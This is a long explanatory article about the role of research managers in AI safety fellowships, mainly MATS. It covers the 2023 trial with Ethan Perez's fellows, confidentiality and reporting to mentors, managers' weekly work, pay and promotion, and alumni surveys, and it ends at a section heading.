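# Research managers in AI safety fellowships and the path to leading a team

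## Fellowships, mentors and research managers

An AI safety fellowship is a paid, full-time research placement for people who are new to AI safety, the study of how to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. It typically lasts about three months. Each fellow works on a project under a mentor, a senior researcher who supervises the content of the research and often works at an AI company or a research non-profit. Some fellowships also provide a research manager, a member of the fellowship's own staff who helps fellows and mentors with planning, progress, communication and careers, but usually does not supervise the science.

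Fellowships are now the usual way into AI safety research. In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run AI safety training programmes, counted more than 20 research fellowships and expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to take part that year. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring in the field.

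MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is one of the best documented AI safety fellowships. It began in late 2021 with a pilot of five people and had 631 alumni by the time it opened applications for its first cohort of 2027. On its *Summer 2026* page, MATS announced its largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Fellows work mostly from offices in Berkeley and London. They get a stipend of $6,400 a month, housing, meals and a budget for computing.

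### How a fellowship works

Applicants to MATS choose among seven tracks: Empirical, Theory, Strategy & Forecasting, Policy & Governance, Systems Security, Biosecurity, and Founding & Field-Building. Each track contains several streams, each with one research agenda and one or more mentors. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS selected applicants in three stages. Everyone filled in a general application, which included a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who advanced took central evaluations, which in the Empirical track tested programming and research judgement. Mentors then ranked the applicants to their own streams, often after interviews and work tests, and a matching process combined the mentors' rankings with the applicants' own.

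Ryan Kidd, a co-founder of MATS, told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that MATS accepts about 7% of applicants. Kidd said it picks the people it can bring fastest into roles as research leads and field-builders, rather than those it could improve most. He thinks this selection matters more than the training. Anyone who judges MATS by its alumni's later careers has to allow for this selection, since some of them would have led projects anyway.

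The main phase lasts 10 to 12 weeks. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, fellows can expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between, but the mentors' own descriptions on that page vary widely. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group in Berkeley, two or three hours a week is not uncommon. One biosecurity mentor offers half an hour on Mondays and half an hour on Thursdays, and warns applicants not to expect help with debugging code. A MATS research manager writes in *Advice for budding research managers/coaches after 6 months* that the default meeting is only 30 minutes a week, so a fellow working 40 hours a week may have the mentor's full attention for an hour or less.

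Not every fellow chooses their research question, either. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction but let fellows decide how to pursue it. Mentors at Anthropic pitch projects in the first week, and fellows try some for about a week before stating their preferences. One biosecurity mentor lets the fellow pick almost anything within a broad theme. A fellow can therefore finish the main phase with a good paper under way but no practice at deciding what is worth studying.

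Midway through, fellows traditionally submit a research plan. Kidd described it to Haimes as a test of whether they can justify their work by explaining which danger from AI it addresses, how it would reduce that danger, and what they propose to do. At the end they present their results at a symposium. Fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, and in recent cohorts about 80% of those who applied got one. MATS (2026) bases the decision on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's milestones. It expects fellows to work with high autonomy by then. About three-quarters of fellows continue, so the extension phase accounts for some 60% of all the time fellows spend at MATS. If MATS teaches people to lead research, much of the teaching presumably happens during the extension and not in the first three months.

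The mentor generally judges the research and the research manager helps with nearly everything else, though the roles overlap. *Advice for budding research managers/coaches after 6 months* describes the mentor and fellow discussing what the fellow did last week and what to do next. It describes the manager helping the fellow make good use of that short meeting, holding the fellow to deadlines, and helping with job applications, quarrels with collaborators and sleep. MATS also lists research strategy among the things its managers help with. Jeffrey Heninger, a research manager at MATS, places the job somewhere between researcher and teacher: some fellows want to go into the details of their topic, others want a schedule, and others want someone to talk to when the work is going badly.

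### Why people who can lead seem scarce

A research lead chooses the direction of a research project or team and answers for its results. A programme lead runs a fellowship, an office or a staff team. Job titles do not distinguish between the two roles. On the MATS staff list, for instance, the leader of the "Research team" is in charge of support for fellows' research, which makes her a programme lead in this sense.

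People who argue that research leads are scarce usually point to limited supervision. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly in technical AI safety. Many able juniors were entering the field, and some organisations had the money to hire them. But a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations hired people who needed almost no supervision, ideally people who could already set a research agenda. That leaves juniors with few places to become senior, which prolongs the shortage of research leads.

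These employers most wanted "research taste", which they also found hardest to teach. MATS uses the phrase to mean the ability to spot promising directions, scope a project sensibly and set priorities without constant guidance. The interviewees also complained that a three-month fellowship project is often too short to show whether a fellow is independent or only works well under close supervision. They trusted references from researchers they knew, ideally ones who had worked with the candidate.

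Other employers gave a similar account to BlueDot, which runs introductory courses in AI safety. In *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, more than ten hiring managers said their main difficulty was finding people who can own and lead work independently. But neither set of interviews counted vacancies, and some evidence points to other shortages. In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Barnes (2025) reported that 38 heads of organisations found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know AI. Research leads are not on the list. Kairos and Constellation think the tightest shortage is of generalists, such as programme managers and founders (they were launching a programme to train generalists at the time, just as MATS exists to train researchers). *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*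 found only anecdotes about the supply of leaders, and no systematic data. A shortage of people who can supervise research looks likely, but nobody seems to have measured it.

### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from an earlier round of interviews, which MATS held in 2024 with 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders. One aim was to check the common claim that AI safety lacks research leadership more than anything else. The claim held mainly for mid-sized organisations, and even there skill with people often mattered more than original ideas.

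MATS drew three types from those conversations, and Kidd later explained them to Haimes. A Connector combines ideas from different disciplines and opens new lines of research. An Iterator has strong research taste and forms and tests hypotheses within an established line of research. Kidd gave his own doctorate in quantum physics as an example. An Amplifier can follow the technical work but contributes mainly by managing, organising and communicating, so the results appear in what other people achieve. The nearest equivalent in the software industry is the technical programme manager.

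In 2024 Iterators were in demand nearly everywhere, and organisations of 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers most. Few wanted another Connector. Heads of laboratories told Kidd they had more ideas than people to carry them out. In late 2025 Iterators were still the first choice for technical research, but most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily work of running experiments. Demand for Amplifiers was growing too. If those expectations are right, choosing a direction and managing people will both become more valuable relative to carrying out someone else's plan.

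Research managers at MATS are Amplifiers, while most research leads are not. Kidd distinguished the two roles when Haimes conflated them, saying that the people MATS selects go on to very technical roles and that relatively few alumni have become Amplifiers.

### Two jobs with one title

*The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, a January 2026 newsletter article from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reported Kidd's view that research management seems to be a substantial bottleneck. The job requires some familiarity with AI safety research, people skills and management experience, but people who know the research usually want to do it themselves. A good research manager need not be a great researcher, and project managers, people managers and executive coaches can all do the job well. MATS's research managers, for example, include a former data analyst for a baseball team, a former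 US diplomat and several people with doctorates in machine learning. Kidd has a stake in this view because MATS employs many research managers, although 80,000 Hours added that other leaders in the field were telling it similar things.

Employers use the title "Research Manager" for two different jobs, so this could easily be misread as one more report that research leads are scarce. When the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, advertised for a "Research Manager" in 2026, it wanted a senior researcher to run a team. Its *Research Manager* advertisement says that research ability weighs most, and that the organisation would sooner train a strong researcher to manage than hire a manager with weaker research instincts. That is close to the opposite of Kidd's advice, but both can be right because the jobs are different. Anthropic's *Research Manager, Biological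 Safety* is also the head of a research engineering team, but Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's *Research Manager, AI Safety* is a fellowship post for someone who keeps complex projects on track and enjoys learning about many research agendas.

Some posts fall in between. Anthropic splits the leadership of its interpretability team, which studies how language models work internally, between a manager and a research lead. The manager handles execution, careers and performance, while the research lead manages no one. Even experienced observers use "research manager" in more than one sense. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* places research managers among the senior research positions that are hard to fill, and in the next sentence repeats that a research manager need not be a great researcher.

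The difference matters because hiring more fellowship staff does not directly fill the shortage of people to head research teams. An executive coach who joins MATS, for example, does not add to the supply of people who can set an agenda. But research managers may help indirectly. Daniel Filan, writing as a senior research manager at MATS, argued that good mentorship is a serious bottleneck in the field and that research managers relieve it. If a manager handles planning, follow-up and career advice, the mentor can spend their limited time on the research. That would stretch the existing supply of research leads, though it might not produce new ones.

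### What a research lead must be able to do

The Center for AI Safety's advertisement is useful here because it spells out what running a team involves. Together with what employers told MATS and BlueDot, it suggests five abilities:

- Choosing a question: telling a promising direction from a poor one, noticing when a result does not hold up, and dropping work that is not worth finishing.
- Planning: turning a broad aim into experiments with owners and deadlines, and catching delays early.
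- Directing other people: giving honest feedback, getting a stuck colleague moving again, settling conflicts, and hiring.
- Dealing with seniors and funders. Part of this is managing up, which means keeping one's own supervisor informed and getting from them the decisions and help one needs. Someone who starts a new group must also win references from established researchers, and then, as Kidd described it to Haimes, often has three to six months of initial funding in which to show something.
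- Publishing: writing the work up, getting it through review, and standing behind the results.

Fellows practise these skills unevenly during the main phase of a fellowship. Every MATS fellow has to plan, and most extension fellows leave with at least one paper at a major machine-learning conference, according to MATS's *Program Manager* (2026) advertisement. How much fellows practise choosing the question depends on the stream. Directing other people is not a standard part of the programme, since each fellow has their own project, though Kidd says that many fellows have practised this elsewhere by mentoring in part-time programmes for beginners.

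A research manager may teach a fellow any of these abilities, for example by working out with them how to put a hard decision to the mentor. The manager may instead do the task for the fellow, which saves time but may leave the fellow no better at it. Or the manager may be the one who develops the ability, by watching a dozen projects succeed or stall and learning to see why. Do research managers help fellows lead their own projects sooner, and do the managers themselves become leads?

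## The 2023 trial at MATS that created the position

MATS had no research managers until the autumn of 2023. Fellows who wanted help with something other than the science could go to a coaching service called Scholar Support, which already covered planning, productivity and careers. The main changes in the trial that replaced it were that every fellow had to attend and the mentor got a report afterwards.

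### Scholar Support

In summer 2023 MATS had five coaches for 60 fellows. A fellow could book a one-to-one session to scope a project, choose between research directions, stop procrastinating, plan a career or work out how to raise something with a mentor. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues) gives three reasons for offering the sessions. Mentors had little time and spent it on technical questions. A specialist coach might give better advice on careers or work habits than a machine-learning researcher would. Fellows also had a motive to hide their difficulties from mentors, because a mentor's endorsement counted towards an extension and could also reach outside funders.

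MATS therefore kept what fellows told the coaches from anyone who evaluated the fellows, including mentors. It called this an airgap, a computer security term for keeping a machine disconnected from any network.

Attendance was optional, and fellows used the service unevenly. Of the 60 fellows, 49 booked at least one session. Ten fellows accounted for half of the 160 hours, or about an hour a week each, while the other 39 averaged roughly two hours over the whole eight weeks. Users gave an average of 7.9 out of 10 when asked how likely they were to recommend the service, the same average that fellows in the next cohort gave research managers. Rocket and colleagues also asked users how large a grant would have been worth as much to them as the coaching. The median answer was $750 and the mean was $3,705, pulled up by one fellow who answered $40,000 and confirmed it wasn't a typo. A few fellows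 seem to have gained a lot and most gained a little. The figures can't show whether the light users needed little help or were just slow to ask for it.

The coaches met fellows and reported to MATS's leadership, but did not usually meet mentors. Two fellows with the same mentor could have different coaches. If both fellows were stuck because they had misunderstood what their mentor wanted, each coach would hear about only one confused fellow and would have little reason to suspect that the mentor's instructions were unclear.

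By the end of the summer, the coaches suspected that their confidentiality rules were too strict. Mentors were missing news about their fellows' progress, and coaches didn't always know what a mentor was trying to achieve, especially when the mentor's plans changed partway through. Rocket and colleagues announced that the team would start summarising fellows' research problems for mentors, "with scholar consent".

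### The trial with Ethan Perez's fellows

MATS ran the trial during the extension phase that began in September 2023. The mentor was Ethan Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who designed the trial with the coordinator of MATS's London programme. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (2024), the main account of the trial, gives the coordinator's job title but no name. The coordinator was almost certainly Henry Sleight. On his personal page, *Hi, I'm Henry!*, Sleight writes that he led the London programme before moving to Constellation, where he manages the Anthropic Fellows Program. He has mentioned elsewhere that he wrote reports for Perez.

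Each of Perez's fellows had a compulsory weekly check-in with the coordinator. The coordinator asked each of them how the project was going, what was holding it up, whether their computing needs had changed, and whether they had any feedback for Perez. The coordinator then wrote Perez a weekly report on each fellow's progress and problems. Speaking to all of Perez's fellows allowed the coordinator to notice when several had the same problem. The coordinator also got to know Perez, while few of the Scholar Support coaches could have got to know the mentors of the fellows they saw.

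The four questions are modest. The one about computing is almost clerical, though a fellow who runs out of computing time may lose days of work. The one about feedback let a fellow criticise Perez without doing it in front of him. None of the questions covers whether the fellow is working on the right problem, so that judgement stayed with Perez and the fellow.

Perez said that the notes gave him "almost all of the value of my 1:1 check-ins" and raised things he would have liked to know earlier. His only regret was that they hadn't started sooner. MATS said the trial had exceeded its expectations, and it made research management its main form of support for the next cohort, which had 63 fellows and started in January 2024. From April it formalized the arrangement for the extension fellows in London, where the team grew to two full-time staff, according to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*.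 It also planned to hire three or four more research managers for that summer.

This was a lot to build on one mentor's opinion. Perez had helped design the trial, there was no comparison group, and MATS published no separate results for his fellows. He also had several fellows, so a summary across all of them was more useful to him than it would be to a mentor with only one. His verdict is good evidence that the reports kept a busy mentor informed, but it doesn't show whether his fellows became better at running research.

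### What fellows will tell a manager

A compulsory meeting might bring out more than an optional one because a fellow who books a coaching session first has to decide that something is wrong, and may worry about how the request will look. When everyone on the stream has a meeting, attending one doesn't suggest that a fellow has a problem. Sleight thought research management was worth more than Scholar Support because staff went to every fellow on a stream instead of waiting for fellows to come to them with a problem.

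*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* gives examples of how research managers helped mentors the following winter. One mentor switched from group to individual meetings after hearing from the manager that the fellows wanted this. Another valued having a check on anything a fellow didn't say directly. A third said the manager picked up small doubts and dissatisfactions that the mentor would otherwise have noticed much later or not at all, so the mentor could deal with them at the next meeting.

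But these examples also show that the airgap had let fellows be frank with a coach, because the coach would not tell the mentor what they said. A research manager's job includes reporting to the mentor. If a fellow admits to wasting two weeks and the manager tells the mentor, the fellow will probably say less next time, and so will any friends who hear about it. The manager would then get the same edited version of events that the mentor used to get.

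A reader of the summer retrospective had already seen the value of letting fellows get help with a weakness without having to trust evaluators to judge it fairly. Ideally, this reader thought, fellows could trust evaluators with such information, but that would be hard to achieve. In the meantime, MATS could tell mentors how common problems such as depression were without saying who had them. That would help mentors understand fellows in general, but it wouldn't have helped Perez find out which of his fellows was stuck.

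MATS relied on consent instead, which can take different forms in practice. Sleight had fellows edit his reports before he sent them to Perez, so they could correct mistakes and object to sharing anything they wanted kept private. *About my Job*, Cameron Holmes's account of working as a research manager in London in 2025, describes summarising meeting notes for mentors after removing anything sensitive. Holmes puts the duty to the fellow first, but with this approach the manager decides what counts as sensitive, so a lot depends on the manager's judgement and loyalties.

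Even a fellow who sees the draft may not feel free to change it much. The check-in is compulsory, the mentor expects a report, and a missing paragraph about the week's results would be easy to notice. The mentor is also not the only audience. *What I like about MATS and research management*, written by a research manager, says that part of the job is helping MATS keep track of fellows' engagement, and MATS decides who gets an extension.

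The trial tested candour under fairly easy conditions, because Perez's fellows probably had less to fear from speaking openly than later fellows did. They were already in the extension phase, so they had passed MATS's own selection, although they might still have wanted a reference or a job from Perez. When MATS moved the arrangement into the main phase in January 2024, fellows were talking to managers before their mentors had decided whether to endorse them.

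MATS kept a separate Community Manager for emotional support and for conflicts, including those with mentors, so fellows still had someone outside the reporting line. At least some fellows trusted their research managers anyway. One said the most useful thing about theirs was having "someone I can safely talk with" about dilemmas and confusions.

How the mentor responds to bad news matters at least as much as the rules. *What makes for good research managers mentors and leaders*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats prompt and open reporting of negative results as one of the strongest signs of a healthy research group. It warns that poor managers reward people for saying that everything is going to plan. Fellows could easily start saying the same in their weekly reports if they find that a bad week counts against them.

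### Who should write the report

After MATS published its winter retrospective in May 2024, a reader suggested that, as a programme went on, research managers should stop writing weekly reports for mentors and start helping fellows write their own. This would give fellows practice at managing up, which the reader suspected was among the most important soft skills for success in research.

A member of MATS's staff agreed that the skill mattered but thought the main phase was the wrong time to teach it. Fellows had only ten weeks to finish a project. They had come for technical depth and research understanding, which MATS was well placed to offer, and could in theory learn general skills elsewhere. Teaching report-writing also took managers' time away from planning projects and helping fellows who were stuck. The staff member suggested holding a workshop late in the main phase or teaching the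 skill during the extension, which then lasted four months and in which fellows worked more independently. Some of the one-to-one meetings near the end of the main phase might also have room for it.

Sleight also replied, and the choice troubled him less. He already spent a fair amount of time helping people prepare for meetings with their supervisors, and he mentioned that fellows used to edit his reports to Perez. He wrote the first drafts, but the fellows at least had to think about whether they were right.

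MATS's own measure of research ability gives some support to the staff member's view. In the winter survey, fellows rated how well they could revise a research direction independently, on a scale from 1 to 10. A 5 meant they could tell when they were stuck but not necessarily find a better direction, and a 10 meant "You could be a research team lead". On this scale, a lead is someone with good research judgement, and ten weeks is a short time to improve it. Every hour a manager saves a fellow could be spent running another experiment and learning from the result.

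But the scale leaves out most of the other abilities a lead needs, and a research manager's help affects practice at them in different ways.

Having a research manager probably helps fellows plan. If a manager asks every week what is holding up the project, the fellow has to find an answer, and after a couple of months may start asking the question unprompted. One fellow found it useful to go over what they had achieved each week and what came next. But the habit may not outlast the meetings. Another fellow praised the support so highly that they thought it "crazy" not to have a research manager the rest of the time, which is slightly worrying because they may soon be working alone.

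A research manager's help can leave a fellow with no practice in managing up. Suppose a fellow's experiment has failed twice, and the fellow can't decide whether to repair it or drop it. If the manager notices this and puts it in the report, the mentor can arrive at the next meeting with an opinion, and the project may move several days sooner. But the fellow hasn't had to recognise that the decision needs a senior person, set out the options or admit the failures, all of which a research lead with a worried funder has to do. The manager has practised most of these skills. The MATS staff member said managing up was a main focus of research managers' training, while fellows learned it only indirectly.

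Written milestones raise a similar problem. One mentor was grateful that a manager had helped a fellow with reports, because the manager knew what structure MATS expected and the mentor could concentrate on the content. The mentor didn't say whether the manager or the fellow structured the reports, so it's unclear whether the fellow learned to do it.

The shortage of time is also a weaker objection than it looks. A fellow who spent half an hour a week writing a short update would use about five of the 400 hours in a ten-week programme. The manager would spend less time writing and could use the time saved to comment on the draft. If the lesson had been postponed to the extension, many fellows would have left without it, because only 36 of the 63 had a place in the next extension at the time of the retrospective. Fellows may also struggle to learn it "elsewhere", since many employers told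 MATS that they wanted people who already needed little supervision.

A gradual handover seems better than either the manager or the fellow writing every report. In the first few weeks, a new fellow may not know which problems a mentor would want to hear about, and the manager's reports can show which ones to include. After that, the fellow could edit the manager's drafts, as Perez's fellows did, and then write the reports alone before the main phase ends. The manager would still hold the check-ins and so could notice if the fellow left bad news out of a report. MATS has not published a comparison of fellows who wrote their own reports with those whose managers wrote them, so the benefit to fellows who later lead teams remains a guess.

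In 2025 the London managers still did some of both. Holmes, who worked mostly with extension fellows, helped them work out what they needed from their mentors and communicate their results. The list of things a research manager could do still included summarising meeting notes for mentors, even in the phase that MATS's staff had suggested for teaching fellows to do this themselves.

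## What MATS research managers do now

The 2023 trial centred on a weekly report to the mentor, which is now one of a research manager's many tasks. Cameron Holmes joined the London team after ten years as a technical product manager in finance. He said he tried to offer fellows project planning, coaching on work habits, some research supervision, comments on papers, interview practice, introductions to possible collaborators, and help with MATS's procedures. He didn't claim to provide all of it. With some fellows, he did little more than check their progress each week.

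### One fellow's week

Holmes met each fellow for about half an hour a week and spent roughly another hour on follow-up, though this varied by week. Suppose a fellow sees the manager on Tuesday and the mentor on Thursday. Since the last meeting, the fellow has run three experiments, one of which didn't turn out as hoped.

The manager asks how the fellow is and how the project is going, and they discuss the results. The manager then looks for weaknesses in next week's plan, such as whether repeating the third experiment would settle anything and whether there is an easier way to find out why it failed. They agree on goals and discuss what the fellow needs from the mentor on Thursday. The mentor might need only a few minutes to answer if the fellow asks whether to investigate the failed experiment or drop it, while a fellow who just says the results are confusing may spend half the meeting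 explaining why.

The mentor meeting can shape a fellow's whole week. beyarkay's *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* (2026) describes these meetings in Team Shard, the stream mentored by Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic, during the January to March 2026 cohort. Every Thursday morning, beyarkay and a teammate had just under an hour to present the past week's experiments and plan the next ones. Sometimes they learned that a full day's work could never have worked out. A manager who heard about the experiment on Tuesday might have saved them part of that day, but only if the manager could spot the flaw.

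The manager spends the follow-up hour on whatever came up in the meeting, which might mean commenting on a project plan or draft paper, or sorting out a problem with expenses or computing. The practical help can be important. MATS budgeted $1,000 of computing a week for each fellow in beyarkay's cohort, but beyarkay and the teammate needed another $3,000.

Managers also read fellows' applications for jobs, grants and doctorates, and hold mock interviews. beyarkay advises most newcomers not to apply for jobs during the main phase, because interviews take a lot of preparation and a good reference from the mentor is worth more. On this view, managers should save CV help for newcomers until the extension. The advice applies less to fellows who already have a strong record, since the reference adds less.

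Asking how the fellow is doing also has a practical purpose. By beyarkay's estimate, most fellows worked 10 to 12 hours on weekdays and some hours at weekends. beyarkay found this surprisingly sustainable, but a fellow who didn't might be reluctant to tell their mentor.

Daniel Filan suggested roughly six fellows per manager. At Holmes's rate, six fellows would take about nine hours of a 40-hour week. Managers spend some of the remaining time on mentors and on MATS itself. By the time Holmes wrote his account, he had become a senior manager with half his earlier number of fellows, and direct research management took less than half his time. His other work included planning events, drafting policies, looking for office space and setting up a catering system. Holmes found these projects less rewarding than working with fellows, though he thought some of them might have more impact. The manager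 who prefers the title "research coach" went further and thought the most valuable thing a person could do at MATS was to help it grow.

### What the manager does for the mentor

beyarkay describes MATS as a kind of broker between independent mentors and independent fellows. Mentors have full-time jobs elsewhere and are no more part of MATS than the fellows are, so the research manager represents MATS in many of their dealings with each other.

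Besides progress updates, Holmes lists helping fellows prepare demonstrations for the mentor, planning milestones for a whole stream and running project management sessions. In its current *Research Manager* advertisement (updated October 2026), MATS asks managers to organise and lead research meetings, and suggests that those with management experience could support mentors in managing people. MATS's *Senior Research Manager* (2025) advertisement includes helping mentors clarify their research goals. So the manager may be coaching the mentor as well as the fellow.

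Some managers are more closely involved in the research than others. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the technical and safety features of deployed AI agents, thanks the research manager Keivan Navaie for organisational help and research support. One of the two authors on MATS stipends led the project, developed the method and coordinated the annotations, to which six other people contributed. Two senior authors supervised. Navaie seems to have left the fellow in charge of an unusually large team for a fellowship project. Filan, by contrast, co-authored one of his fellows' papers, and MATS tells applicants that other managers have done the same.

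### How much science the job requires

MATS's managers have used an exercise borrowed from role-playing games to think about their strengths. Each manager spreads 15 points over the main parts of the job. Holmes gave himself six for people management, four for research supervision, three for project management and two for life coaching. Others divided their points very differently. Holmes thinks part of the skill is knowing one's own strengths and quickly spotting which fellows need them.

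The four points for supervision matter because Holmes thought a manager should challenge fellows as well as support them. He tried to challenge their plans, their conclusions and their account of how the work would reduce the danger from AI, though this didn't come naturally to him. He thought a manager who defers too much fails the fellow, for example by encouraging them early in a project when they are about to run uninformative experiments.

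Opinions differ on whether a manager can do that without understanding the research. Filan, Jeffrey Heninger and Avery Griffin wrote in a MATS recruitment post that managers need relevant knowledge and research experience to give helpful feedback, and that friendliness and support are not enough. The research coach thinks wanting to help people is the only thing a manager can't learn. In the coach's view, managers can learn about AI safety later and don't need to want to do research. Their backgrounds may have shaped these views. Filan has a background in academic AI research, Heninger worked on nuclear fusion and Griffin was a MATS fellow, while the research coach dislikes doing research.

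Holmes falls between them. He found he could often help without a deep grasp of the technical work by discussing "The Project With Alice" in the abstract, asking the fellow about priorities, collaborators and doubts.

Two examples from beyarkay's fellowship suggest where careful questioning stops working. beyarkay often asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to arrange a blind review of two datasets, in which the reviewer had to guess what behaviour one of them showed. Claude frequently put the behaviour's name in the file name. A manager with no training in machine learning could catch that by asking exactly what the reviewer could see. But beyarkay also nearly pursued two ideas that other researchers were already working on, and found out only by chatting to fellows over dinner. A manager who didn't know the field or the people in it could not have discovered this by asking careful questions.

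General questions can therefore expose muddled reasoning, but judging whether a research direction is promising usually takes some knowledge of the subject. A manager with six fellows may have six subjects and can't know them all. Heninger, Filan and Griffin ask for enough research experience to follow a project, rather than expertise in it, so they and the research coach disagree partly about what a manager should know on the first day.

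MATS currently advertises for research managers with two to five years' experience in some combination of project management, research management, people management, technical research, policy and mentoring. Someone could qualify without having done technical research, although MATS does ask for familiarity with the basic ideas of AI safety. It invites managers to bring expertise in one of four areas: theory, engineering, management or communication. A theory specialist comments on research directions and an engineering specialist helps fellows write better research code, so the two would get quite different practice from the same job.

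### Staff, pay and promotion

In November 2026, the MATS team page listed 28 people as research managers, including one senior manager. Three more people appeared among them without job titles, so the total may be 31. At least 11 of the 28 have doctorates, five of them in machine learning or closely related work. The rest include a former actuary, a structural engineer and a lawyer who ran an organisation that lobbied Congress on AI safety. At least one research manager previously led research, as chief science officer at a start-up that came out of MATS.

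MATS offers research managers $130,000 to $180,000 a year in Berkeley and £85,000 to £130,000 in London. Senior managers can earn up to $200,000 in Berkeley and £150,000 in London. The research coach called the pay excellent by most standards but small compared with what a large technology company or AI laboratory might offer. The gap probably matters most to applicants with strong technical skills, who could apply to those laboratories instead.

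The next step up is leading other research managers. When MATS advertised the senior post in December 2025, it asked for at least three years of management experience and two in a technical industry. A senior manager would start with three or four research managers, meet each of them weekly, and help with hiring and performance reviews. In the 2026 advertisement, the team is one to four people, and MATS says it will rarely appoint outsiders directly to the senior post.

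MATS expected each of these teams to support roughly 20 to 64 fellows. In a team with four research managers, each would support five to 16 fellows if the senior manager took none. Filan's figure of six is near the bottom of that range. At Holmes's rate, 16 fellows would take 24 hours a week, not counting time with mentors, so managers at the top of the range presumably give each fellow less time.

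The staff list doesn't quite match this structure. If each senior manager led at most four people, the 27 ordinary managers would need at least seven senior managers, but MATS lists one. Either most managers report to somebody with a different title, or the page doesn't show recent promotions. Holmes's account shows that the senior role existed in practice. He met weekly with the managers under him, handled their hardest cases, and ran a session where the London team discussed difficult situations with the names removed.

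MATS tells applicants that research managers have gone on to "lead their own teams of Research Managers, and spearhead major initiatives at MATS". Research managers do seem to move into leadership there, since the current chief of staff and interim scientific director both held the job, but these are programme leadership roles. MATS also offers managers professional development and a chance to learn from leading researchers, but it doesn't suggest that the job leads to running a research team.

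### What recent fellows say

beyarkay found the research managers "very surprisingly helpful" and advised future fellows to think of them as life coaches who specialise in research, and not as ordinary managers. One of Heninger's fellows was more emphatic. Commenting on the recruitment post that Heninger had helped write, this fellow estimated that having him as a manager had improved their productivity and future results by more than 100%. The fellow had done research projects before MATS and could imagine being much more miserable and much less productive without him. This is far above the average gain of 18% that Filan quotes from fellows' own estimates, and a fellow who comments in public on a manager's post is likely to be one of the satisfied ones.

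A survey of former fellows gives a cooler picture. In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked alumni what had made the difference to their careers, and 123 people responded:

| What alumni credited | Number of respondents |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from the MATS team | 13 |

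Even the 13 may not all have meant research managers, because other MATS staff also support fellows individually. Some respondents also attended before MATS had any research managers. But the answers, including six marked "other", add up to 126, so people seem to have named about one thing each. Someone who valued their manager could easily have chosen the mentor's reference instead, and a manager may have contributed to the extra skill or the stronger CV. The respondents were volunteers and probably happier with MATS than the average alumnus. The survey suggests that few alumni regard staff support as the main thing they got from MATS, though many may have found it useful.

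Public criticism of research managers by recent fellows is hard to find, but this is weak evidence that everyone was satisfied, since fellows have reasons to keep complaints private. What fellows thank other people for is more informative. On their page for applicants, Turner and Cloud quote former members of Team Shard, several of them from 2025. One learned from Cloud how to design and run experiments, write, and think about whether research will have any effect. Another learned to form opinions about AI safety and turn them into hypotheses that experiments could test. None of the quotations mentions a research manager. Mentors recruiting for their own stream would choose quotations about mentors, but employers find these skills scarce, and the fellows say they learned them from their mentors.

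Team Shard is also unusual. Each fellow gets about 45 minutes a week with Turner, plus a team lunch and occasional meetings with Cloud. The group beyarkay was in spent around five of its 12 weeks looking for a good project, while most teams, according to beyarkay, spend two at most. A fellow whose mentor offers a short remote call and a ready-made project might depend much more on the manager to discuss whether the project is a good idea.

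### Which tasks prepare a manager to lead research

A manager's work involves all five abilities a research lead needs, from choosing a question to publishing, but someone else often makes the decision or takes the risk.

| Task | What the manager practises | What the manager usually doesn't do |
|---|---|---|
| Challenging a fellow's plan | Judging whether an experiment or direction is worth the time | Choose the direction and live with the choice |
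| Setting goals and preparing milestones | Planning several projects at once and noticing delays | Answer for the scientific result |
| Updating mentors and preparing fellows to meet them | Finding the decision a senior person needs to make | Ask for money or support for their own research |
| Commenting on drafts | Seeing where an argument or a paper is weak | Run the experiments and defend them to reviewers |
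| Weekly one-to-one meetings | Giving honest feedback and getting people moving again | Hire the fellows or assign their work |
| Leading other research managers | Hiring, performance reviews and handling hard cases | Direct research |
| Expenses, events and office space | Running an organisation | Anything specific to research |

Challenging plans is probably the most valuable of these for a future research lead, and the one that varies most between managers. A manager who specialises in theory may do it in every meeting, while one who mainly keeps fellows to a schedule may hardly do it at all. MATS ran three cohorts in 2026, so a manager with six new fellows in each could watch 18 projects begin in a year, while a fellow usually sees one from the inside. A manager who wrote down in the second week which projects seemed promising, and checked at the end, could learn a good deal about research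 taste. But they still wouldn't have had to give up three months of their own work because the question turned out to be bad.

Research managers mostly gain responsibility for people through promotion. An ordinary manager can encourage or warn a fellow but has no authority over the project, so the job is good practice for persuading people but not for making decisions. Senior managers make decisions about staff and report each week to MATS's research director or London director on which fellows and projects are in trouble. MATS judges their teams by feedback from fellows and mentors and by the completion of milestones. Most of this work would be familiar to a research lead at a laboratory, who must also decide what the team studies and answer for its findings.

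## The MATS survey of 2023–24 on what research managers added

MATS has published one detailed evaluation of its research managers, in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (May 2024). At the end of that winter's programme, MATS asked fellows and mentors how valuable the managers had been to them. The job was only a few months old and the cohort was about half the size of recent ones, so the figures reflect the early days of research management, and today's managers may do better or worse.

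MATS doesn't seem to have published a comparable survey since. In September 2024 it reported on the careers of 72 alumni, but they had all attended between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023, before MATS had research managers.

### Who answered and what MATS asked

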